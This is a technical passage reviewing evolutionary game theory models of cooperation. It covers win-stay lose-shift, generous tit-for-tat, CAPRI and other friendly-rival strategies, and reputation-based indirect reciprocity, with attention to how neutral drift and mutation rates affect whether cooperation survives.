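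Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, worked out what this means for whole populations. They used a Moran process with rare mutation, an infinitely repeated game and a small chance of mistakes, and asked which strategy a population uses nearly all the time as it becomes large. With ALLC, ALLD and TFT, the answer was ALLD. With WSLS as a fourth strategy, it was WSLS whenever

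b/c > 2,

and ALLD whenever b/c was below 2, for any strength of selection. For prisoner's dilemmas in general, WSLS can prevail only if R > (T + P)/2, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and P the payoff for mutual defection.

TFT never prevailed, but it made the condition easier to meet. Without TFT, the ratio had to exceed 3 under weak selection and about 3.6 under strong selection. WSLS players then have to replace defectors directly, which under weak selection requires them to earn more than ALLD players in an evenly split population. When TFT is available, it can replace ALLD first. A lone WSLS player among TFT players earns as much as they do, and two earn more, so WSLS then takes over. Once established, WSLS only has to resist defectors.

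Imhof and colleagues also calculated the shares of time for 10,000 players under fairly weak selection, with and without GTFT at q = 0.1:

| b/c | ALLD, without GTFT | WSLS, without GTFT | ALLD, with GTFT | GTFT | WSLS, with GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 1% | 36% | 63% | under 1% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 30% | 67% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 97% | 3% | 2% | 94% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | nearly 100% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |

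GTFT does surprisingly well at low benefits, given that a large population with only GTFT, ALLC and ALLD ends up defecting. TFT probably explains much of the difference, because the population can leave ALLD through TFT and avoid the barrier GTFT faces. More generous players did worse, and ALLD was back at 95 per cent when b/c = 1.5 and q = 1/3, the limit of safe generosity.

### The price of win-stay, lose-shift

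WSLS fails when c/b is high because its players cooperate with a constant defector every other round. At c/b = 0.7, the defector averages 0.5 per round and the WSLS residents average 0.3, so the defector can invade without drift.

WSLS also relies on both players moving at the same time. Imhof and colleagues note that it no longer corrects mistakes when players take turns.

A more cautious version of WSLS, which cooperates after mutual defection only with probability s, avoids the first problem. A steady defector gets help in a fraction s/(1 + s) of the rounds, so defecting is unprofitable as long as s is below (b − c)/c. This limit is 0.43 at c/b = 0.7 and 0.053 at c/b = 0.95. The cautious version still exploits ALLC, somewhat more than ordinary WSLS does.

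But cautious players take longer to recover from mistakes between them, because cooperation resumes only when both try it in the same round. A mistake disrupts two rounds between ordinary WSLS players, compared with about ten between cautious players at s = 0.4 and about 440 at s = 0.05. At c/b = 0.95, the cautious strategy therefore helps little unless mistakes are extremely rare.

The full set of memory-1 strategies includes cautious versions of WSLS, yet Tkadlec and colleagues found no substantial cooperation with that set above c/b = 0.5 when mutation was very rare. Even if a suitable strategy exists, a population may not find it often enough, or keep it long enough, to raise cooperation much.

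### Combining tit-for-tat with its opposite

Players who remember two rounds can correct mistakes quickly and still give defectors almost nothing. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched for such strategies by setting three conditions, all for the case in which mistakes are very rare:

- Efficiency: two users of the strategy cooperate almost all the time.
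- Distinguishability: a user earns strictly more than an ALLC partner.
- Defensibility: no partner can draw a user into a repeating sequence of moves in which the user earns less than the partner.

No deterministic memory-1 strategy meets all three. Four of the 65,536 deterministic memory-2 strategies do, and only one of those four also recovers when both players make a mistake at once. Players using it normally play TFT. After making a mistake, they switch to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of the partner's last move, until cooperation is restored or the partner defects twice in a row while they cooperate.

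Here is what happens between two users after one of them slips:

| Round | Player who slipped | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects | Defects |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The player who slipped gains b in round 1 and gives it back in round 3. An ALLC partner would never defect in round 2, so the player who slipped would keep defecting until another mistake ended the episode. Only mistakes by the strategy's user start such episodes, but mistakes by either player end them, so in a long game the ALLC player is exploited in about a third of the rounds.

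WSLS lacks defensibility. Yi and colleagues show that defensibility also makes the combined strategy an equilibrium whenever the cost is below the benefit. Two players' combined payoff can't average more than 2(b − c). Since a partner can't earn more than the user, the partner gets at most half of that, or b − c, which users of the strategy already earn from each other.

Yi and colleagues tested how the strategy evolves alongside the 16 memory-1 strategies that don't randomise. They followed an infinite population with b = 1, c = 0.5, mistakes in 1 per cent of moves and a mutation rate of 0.0001. The new strategy took over virtually the whole population from 99.3 per cent of 4,854 starting mixtures. This result is encouraging, but an infinite population has no drift, and all the competitors had shorter memories, so the test could hardly have revealed a lenient mutant that remembers two rounds.

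### Friendly rivals

In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) extended the search to three rounds of memory. They build on a distinction between partner and rival strategies. Two users of a partner strategy cooperate fully, and anyone who pushes a user's payoff below b − c also ends up below b − c. A user of a rival strategy never earns less than the opponent. GTFT is a partner strategy if its generosity stays within its limit, while ALLD and TFT are rival strategies. Murase and Baek call a strategy a friendly rival if it is both a partner and a rival even when players make rare mistakes.

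Only eight of the 65,536 memory-2 strategies are friendly rivals. Among the 18 quintillion memory-3 strategies, about seven trillion are, or one in 2.6 million. About 61 per cent of these memory-3 friendly rivals also earn more than ALLC when playing against it. Populations of the others can still drift towards ALLC, so being a friendly rival is not enough to prevent drift.

Murase and Baek single out a strategy they call CAPRI, after its rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and in all other cases defect. Its users maintain mutual cooperation, punish a partner's lapse by defecting once, and accept the same punishment for their own lapses. They also resume cooperating when either player cooperates after a run of mutual defection. A single mistake interrupts their cooperation for only two rounds.

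An ALLC player does very badly against a CAPRI player. After defecting by accident, the CAPRI player cooperates once so that the partner can punish. The ALLC player doesn't punish, so none of CAPRI's rules for cooperating applies, and the CAPRI player defects from then on. One further mistake doesn't end the defection, though two in a row can. If mistakes are rare and the game is long, ALLC players therefore keep helping and get almost nothing in return.

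The next table compares these strategies at b = 1 and c = 0.7, for very long games with very rare mistakes. In every case, the residents earn about 0.3 from each other.

| Residents | Rounds in which they exploit ALLC | Lone ALLC player earns | Lone ALLD player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT, q = 0.1 | None | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| WSLS | Half | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| TFT with anti-tit-for-tat | A third | −0.03 | 0 |
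| CAPRI | Nearly all | −0.7 | 0 |

Murase and Baek proved that no mutant has more than a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N friendly rivals, whatever the population size or selection intensity. A mutant playing a resident can't earn more than that resident does, or more than residents earn from each other, and mutants can't earn more among themselves than residents do. Selection therefore can't favor a mutant, but a mutant can still take over by neutral drift.

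In simulations with rare mutation, one mutant in a hundred used CAPRI and the rest used reactive strategies. CAPRI dominated over almost the whole range of benefits, population sizes and error rates tested. But one in a hundred is a very generous rate for a strategy that blind search would almost never find, and again all the competitors had shorter memories.

### What happens when the mutants have long memories too

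Murase and Baek later removed both advantages in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023). They let mutants use any deterministic strategy with up to three rounds of memory. They first drew the memory lengths at random, so that simple strategies such as ALLC and ALLD still appeared often.

In well-mixed populations, friendly rivals made up only about one player in a thousand, which was far more than their share of the mutants but still too few to matter. At b/c = 1.5 in a population of 64, they occasionally surged, but other cooperative strategies then replaced them by neutral drift. The population mostly defected, as it did when players remembered only one round.

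WSLS was also less secure than it had looked. With b/c = 6 and eight players, cooperation was close to 100 per cent when all mutants had one round of memory and about 80 per cent when they could have three. Murase and Baek confirmed that the longer-memory mutants replaced WSLS more easily. Much of its apparent stability came from the absence of dangerous mutants among those with one round of memory.

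A mutant of CAPRI can get past such a defence by changing a single response. CAPRI has one response to each of 64 possible histories, and the mutant differs only in cooperating after three rounds of mutual defection. Two CAPRI players hardly ever reach that history, and need more than one mistake to do so. The mutant therefore earns practically the same as the residents, or slightly more, because it ends these rare episodes sooner.

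Against ALLD, however, the mutant cooperates in two of every five rounds. The defector averages 0.4b, which exceeds b − c when c/b is above 0.6. If the mutant becomes common by drift, defectors can invade at c/b = 0.7, even though ALLC never had a chance to spread.

This is an indirect invasion, which no strategy can rule out. García and van Veelen therefore suggest that the players' cognitive abilities may have only a limited effect on the cycles, and that mutation matters more for the level of cooperation. The 2023 results for well-mixed populations fit that view, at least when mutation is rare.

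Friendly rivals succeeded in a population divided into groups. Murase and Baek simulated 1,000 groups of two, in which players interacted only within their group but sometimes copied outsiders. A player must do no worse than its partner to survive within the pair, and the pair must cooperate to attract imitators from other groups. Friendly rivals meet both conditions, and cooperation came close to 100 per cent even when its benefit was low. When players could remember only one round, cooperative strategies such as WSLS coexisted with defectors and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level.

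Even here, friendly rivals dominated only when mutation made up more than about one in a thousand of the events that brought a new strategy into a group. The rest were imitation of outsiders. When mutation's share was lower, more lenient cooperators drifted in and replaced the friendly rivals. In one run with a share of one in ten thousand, a friendly rival held the majority for a long time, then lost it to a more lenient cooperator, and defectors began to spread.

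Murase and Baek explain that frequent mutation introduces rivals, who exploit the lenient cooperators and remove them. A few defectors help GTFT players in the same way. With 100 groups, the change came at a mutation rate of about one in a hundred. The rate needed fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of groups, much as the minimum rate against neutral drift should fall with N in a well-mixed population. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Murase and Baek's is relative to imitation between groups.

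### Partners who cannot cooperate

Defectors can also be present without mutation. An individual may be too ill, too young or too short of food to help, whatever strategy it has inherited. Lotem, Fishman and Stone drew attention to such individuals, now called phenotypic defectors, in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (1999). In 2001 Thomas Sherratt and Gilbert Roberts applied the idea to direct reciprocity, arguing that these defectors stabilise it by putting indiscriminate cooperators at a disadvantage.

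In the three-strategy model, a handful of players who can only defect would probably be enough to protect reciprocators. Suppose that c = 0.7, q = 0.1, β = 10 and N = 100, and that three of the players can only defect and nobody copies them. GTFT players then earn 0.019 more per round than ALLC players. This cuts a single ALLC mutant's chance of replacing GTFT from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 500 million.

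GTFT's chance of replacing ALLD stays at 1 in 225,000, because the three involuntary defectors make no difference when everybody else defects too. In the rare-mutation limit, the other 97 players would therefore use GTFT more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Without those three, the population defects 99.95 per cent of the time.

Three involuntary defectors would not be enough in a much larger population, where recovering from defection is exponentially harder. By the same approximations, a large population cooperates most of the time only if involuntary defectors make up at least 1.4 per cent of it. They favour cooperation by making cooperative periods last longer than defective ones, not by helping GTFT players to invade ALLD. In a large population, both kinds of period may last too long for anyone to observe their end.

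Involuntary defectors are a better protection for reciprocators than mutant ones because their defection can't spread. If one does well by exploiting ALLC players, its imitators copy its underlying strategy, not the defection. But the protection disappears if reciprocators excuse partners who are unable to help, because they then lose as much to those partners as ALLC players do.

Involuntary defectors, like mutant defectors, protect reciprocators less against small changes in generosity than against ALLC. At c/b = 0.95, a rise in q from 0.01 to 0.06 lets defectors gain, but involuntary defectors select against that rise only about a twentieth as strongly as they select against ALLC.

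When Tkadlec and colleagues had players sometimes act out a random reactive strategy that nobody copied, cooperation also rose, though less than with ordinary mutation. Payoffs help to explain why such random behaviour protects reciprocity less than steady defection should. The next table gives the average differences per round against each kind of partner, at c = 0.7 and q = 0.1:

| Partner | GTFT's lead over ALLC | ALLD's lead over GTFT |
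|---|---|---|
| Involuntary defector | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Player acting out a random reactive strategy | 0.32 | 0.38 |

A player who acts at random gives GTFT only half as much of a lead over ALLC, and gives ALLD more than five times as much of a lead over GTFT. Increasing random behaviour therefore favours defection well before it removes the risk of drift.

In the reputation model of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, letting individuals choose their partners increased cooperation much more than adding involuntary defectors did. Partner choice alone raised cooperation from 52 to 96 per cent.

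Involuntary defectors also fail to keep out some mutants, such as tit-for-two-tats players, who soon stop helping a partner who always defects. GTFT players keep forgiving such a partner occasionally, so involuntary defectors favour tit-for-two-tats over GTFT. Once tit-for-two-tats is common, players who defect every other round can invade. Keeping tit-for-two-tats out requires partners who defect in different patterns, which random behaviour and mutation both provide.

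## Does the same drift threaten cooperation based on reputation?

Players who help only those with a good reputation earn the same as unconditional cooperators (ALLC) as long as nobody defects, so drift can remove them too. Defectors can reverse this drift if they arrive often enough, but only in some models. In others, players who refuse to help lose their own good reputation, and selection then favours ALLC.

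### Reputation in place of repeated meetings

In indirect reciprocity, helping earns a player a good reputation, which leads third parties to help that player in return. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled this in two papers, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each player has an image score that rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Players help anyone whose score is at least as high as their own threshold. A very low threshold amounts to ALLC and a very high one to ALLD, while players with a threshold near zero are discriminators.

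Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with b = 1, c = 0.1 and a mutation rate of 0.001, and the populations cycled endlessly. Discriminators kept defectors out until players with much lower thresholds drifted in. Defectors followed, and strict discriminators later displaced them. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional cooperators. These populations produced only one mutant every ten generations, which would be too few to hold back drift if the estimates for direct reciprocity applied here.

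### Three outcomes of an invasion

To explain the cycles, Nowak and Sigmund analysed an infinite population in which each player's score is either good or bad. In every round, each player can help one random partner and receive help from another. Discriminators help any partner in the first round and afterwards only those who helped in the previous round.

Suppose that each generation plays two rounds. If x is the share of discriminators and z the share of defectors, the other two strategies earn this much more than ALLD:

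ALLC: bx − 2c

Discriminators: bx − 2c + cz

Without defectors, z is zero and the two cooperative strategies tie, whatever their shares. The outcome of an invasion by a few defectors depends on where along this line of neutral mixtures the population happens to be:

- If x is above 2c/b, defectors earn less than everybody else and disappear at once.
- If x is between c/(b − c) and 2c/b, defectors spread at first but then die out.
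- If x is below c/(b − c), defectors take over.

All this requires b to be greater than 2c. The middle range has a width of c(b − 2c)/(b(b − c)).

With b = 1 and c = 0.3, the two boundaries are 60 and 43 per cent. If half the population are discriminators when a few defectors arrive, the defectors rise to about 10 per cent and then vanish, leaving 75 per cent discriminators. Failed invasions restore GTFT in much the same way. Nowak and Sigmund call this a Pyrrhic victory for the defectors, because their brief success leaves the population safer than before.

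### Why defectors do better by waiting

Defectors can win only if they arrive rarely, because frequent invasion attempts protect cooperation. Between invasions, chance alone moves the population along the line of neutral mixtures. If defectors arrive often, one will probably appear soon after the share of discriminators falls below the upper boundary, and its failed invasion pushes the share back up. If they arrive rarely, the population may drift through the whole middle range before the next defector appears, and that defector then succeeds.

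For the protection to work, the interval between invasions must be shorter than the time drift needs to cross the middle range. Nowak and Sigmund don't say how long that is or how it grows with population size, but the theory of neutral drift gives a rough answer. Since the net change grows only with the square root of time, crossing a range of width g takes on the order of

Ng²/(x(1 − x))

generations. In the example with c = 0.3, this is about 12 generations for 100 players and 120 for 1,000.

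If a fraction m of mutants defect, a new defector appears every 1/(Num) generations on average. Defectors arrive in time if the mutation rate u is above roughly

x(1 − x)/(mN²g²).

This minimum falls as 1/N², faster than the 1/N found for direct reciprocity, because it is a weaker requirement. It lets ALLC drift past the point where defectors gain and relies on failed invasions to bring ALLC back down. The true minimum must be higher, since most lone defectors die out by chance before they can reduce ALLC.

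### Longer games narrow the safe range

If each generation plays n rounds, defectors start to gain when x falls below nc/((n − 1)b). They can take over when x is below the solution of

x + x² + … + x^(n−1) = c/(b − c).

As n grows, both boundaries approach c/b and the middle range disappears.

Direct reciprocity behaves in the opposite way. *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) applies the timing argument to tit-for-tat (TFT) in games that continue after each round with probability δ. Defectors gain when TFT's share is below c/(δb) and can take over when it is below (1 − δ)c/(δ(b − c)). These are the thresholds for GTFT with q replaced by 1 − δ. TFT can therefore recover from a smaller share when the game is longer.

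The table compares the two kinds of reciprocity at c/b = 0.3, with the same average number of rounds.

| Rounds | Defectors gain below | They take over below, reputation | They take over below, TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| 5 | 38% | 30% | 11% |
| 10 | 33% | 30% | 5% |
| 20 | 32% | 30% | 2% |

If cooperation depends on reputation, with ten rounds and 1,000 players, drift carries the population through the middle range in about five generations. Defectors would have to appear almost constantly to arrive while the population is in that range.

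The difference comes from what a refusal costs. A TFT player who refuses a defector loses nothing with anyone else. A discriminator who does so gets a bad score, and other discriminators then refuse to help in the next round. In a two-round game this doesn't matter, because discriminators refuse only in the last round. With three rounds, their advantage over ALLC becomes

z[c(2 + x) − bx],

which is negative when x exceeds 2c/(b − c), or 86 per cent in the example. Where discriminators are that common, a few defectors therefore help ALLC to spread.

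The timing argument fails altogether if the number of rounds is random. Nowak and Sigmund found that a constant probability δ of another round leaves only one boundary, at x = c/(δb). Defectors disappear above it and take over below it, so there are no temporary invasions. Their payoff formulas also imply that ALLC players earn more than discriminators while defectors are dying out. Each failed invasion therefore leaves a smaller proportion of discriminators among the cooperators, and frequent attempts make the population easier to invade.

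Even for direct reciprocity, Brandt and Sigmund's version of the argument covers only separate invasions. They assume that mutation is too rare to push the strategies' shares steadily in any direction. Their argument therefore leaves out the continuous supply of defectors that gives GTFT players an advantage over ALLC players at moderate mutation rates.

### Did small groups make image scoring look good?

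Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected in 2001 that image scoring did well in the original simulations partly because drift is strong in small groups. Refusing to help someone with a low score lowers the refuser's own score, so selection can work against refusing. In a small group, chance may keep it common anyway. Drift would then sometimes replace discriminators with ALLC and sometimes preserve discriminators that selection would remove.

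The payoff formulas support the premise, since ALLC often does better than discriminators when defectors are present. Nowak and Sigmund found less cooperation in larger groups when players had incomplete information. Strategies that help strangers made up 90 per cent of the population with 20 players, 47 per cent with 50 and 18 per cent with 100.

But these figures can't show how much drift contributed. About ten players observed each act regardless of group size, so players in larger groups knew less about each other, and Nowak and Sigmund attribute the decline to this. Isolating drift would require varying the number of players while keeping the share who observe each act constant.

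### Errors lead the population to the brink

Errors end the exact tie between discriminators and ALLC, but they don't make cooperation safer. Brandt and Sigmund studied players who enter a large population at different times and sometimes fail to give help they intended. Let ε be the probability of such a failure and a the probability of knowing a partner's score. Discriminators help partners they know nothing about.

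An act of help costs c and can bring a return only if it succeeds, the game continues and the next donor is a discriminator who knows about it. Helping therefore pays for itself when

x = c/(δab(1 − ε)).

If discriminators are more common than this, players gain more from a good score than they give up by helping, and ALLC players do better than discriminators because they never refuse to help. If discriminators are less common, they do better than ALLC players because refusing saves them more than they lose by having a worse score. Without defectors, selection therefore moves the population to this value of x. There, players gain as much from helping as they give up, so a defector does as well as everybody else. A small random decline in discriminators is then enough to let defectors take over.

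In *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) stress that this result is general. It doesn't depend on how the number of rounds varies, and it still holds if discriminators distrust strangers or if strategies differ in their error rates. Michael Fishman had earlier found a stable mixture of discriminators and ALLC, but in his model the players all started together and played a fixed number of rounds, which Brandt and Sigmund consider unlikely outside experiments.

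In one model of cooperation based on reputation, selection can counter this drift if players get to know more people as they grow older. In each round, discriminators gain by refusing to help partners they know to be bad. The help they lose in that round depends on whom they refused in the round before, when they knew fewer people and so refused fewer. This gives them an extra advantage, so selection stops at a mixture with more discriminators than are needed to repel defectors.

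However, the margin can be very small. Suppose that c/b = 0.3, one donation in a hundred fails, players live for ten rounds, and all ages are equally common. If the probability of knowing a partner rises steadily from 60 per cent in the first round to 100 per cent in the last, Brandt and Sigmund's formulas give a mixture with 43.3 per cent discriminators, and defectors spread if that share falls below 42.1 per cent. In a population of 100, the difference is about one player. If the probability rises from zero to 100 per cent instead, the margin is about eight percentage points. Their model assumes an infinite population, so it can't be used to calculate how long drift would take to cross either margin.

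### Judging more than one act

Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, showed that errors can stabilise image scoring if players see at least two of a partner's past actions. Their discriminators tolerate a certain number of refusals and so forgive most lapses. Players who help slightly more often than the discriminators therefore gain little. The extra help can lower their net payoff, so players who always help (ALLC) do strictly worse than discriminators.

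The payoff difference between discriminators and ALLC players may be tiny. With b = 1, c = 0.15, two observed actions, one tolerated refusal and a 5 per cent error rate, resident discriminators do better than ALLC, ALLD and stricter discriminators, but a lone ALLC player earns only about 0.00014 less per interaction than a resident. At β = 10, this difference would hardly affect drift in a population of 100, though it would largely prevent ALLC from taking over a population of 10,000.

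### Rules that excuse justified refusals

Image scoring penalises all refusals to help alike. In 1986 Robert Sugden proposed a different rule, called standing, under which players lose their good name for refusing a partner in good standing but not for refusing one in bad standing. *A tale of two defectors*, by Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), reports that standing is evolutionarily stable when players make errors, but image scoring is not.

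Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later examined all 256 rules for judging a donor by the donor's action and the reputations of both players. According to Sigmund (2012) in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, only eight can keep a cooperative population safe from players who act differently, including ALLC and ALLD. Under all of these "leading eight", a good player who refuses to help a bad one keeps a good reputation.

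Sigmund compares two rules for assigning reputations. The mild rule approves of helping a bad player and the stern rule condemns it. Both put ALLC at a disadvantage, provided that errors give some players a bad reputation. If one donation in a hundred fails and everyone agrees on reputations, about 1 per cent of players are bad at any time. Under the mild rule, discriminators can refuse to help them and keep a good reputation. With b = 1 and c = 0.7, this gives discriminators an advantage over ALLC of about 0.007 per round, roughly the advantage GTFT gets from one defector among 100 players. At β = 10, this advantage cuts an ALLC mutant's chance of taking over 100 discriminators from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13,000. Under the stern rule, ALLC players also get a bad reputation for helping bad players and so receive less help, which raises their disadvantage to about 0.017.

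Mild and stern discriminators are neutral towards each other when everyone sees everything, but mixtures of the two can resist defectors, so drift between them is less dangerous than drift towards ALLC. People may not use such rules, however. Sigmund notes that many participants in experiments seem content to judge only whether somebody helped, possibly because finer distinctions take too much effort.

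### When observers disagree

The leading eight depend on agreement about who is good and who is bad. If players miss some interactions and form their own opinions, two observers can judge the same refusal differently. Sigmund reports simulations by Satoshi Uchida in which even a slight lack of information made the stern rule fail. In the long run, players saw one another as good only half the time, as often as if they had decided by tossing coins.

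The mild rule held up better. If observers' opinions are independent, which is nearly true when each act has few observers, Sigmund's approximation gives the share of good opinions as

1/(1 + √ε).

With one failed donation in a hundred, 91 per cent of opinions are still good.

This approximation gives a less reassuring result when extended to ALLC players. A discriminator often refuses somebody the observer considers good, and so loses the observer's good opinion. ALLC players never refuse on purpose, so they have better reputations. A lone ALLC player among mild discriminators therefore earns more than they do whenever c/b is below 1 − √ε, or 0.9 in this example. At c/b = 0.7, selection favours ALLC until discriminators fall to about 73 per cent. At that point defectors earn as much as both, as they do under image scoring with errors.

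In the simulations in *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, most players in cooperative periods were of a type called friend-focused. A second type of cooperator, called Heider agents, eventually replaced them and split the population into opposing camps, which allowed defectors to invade. This resembles an indirect invasion, although the Heider agents may not have spread by neutral drift.

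Finer reputations may reduce the harm from disagreement. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* argues for replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with a graded score, so that a single disputed act seldom changes how others treat a player. But discriminators can do better than ALLC only if they refuse to help someone. If the scoring is so forgiving that almost nobody counts as bad, the two strategies again earn nearly equal payoffs, and drift could still replace one with the other in a small population.
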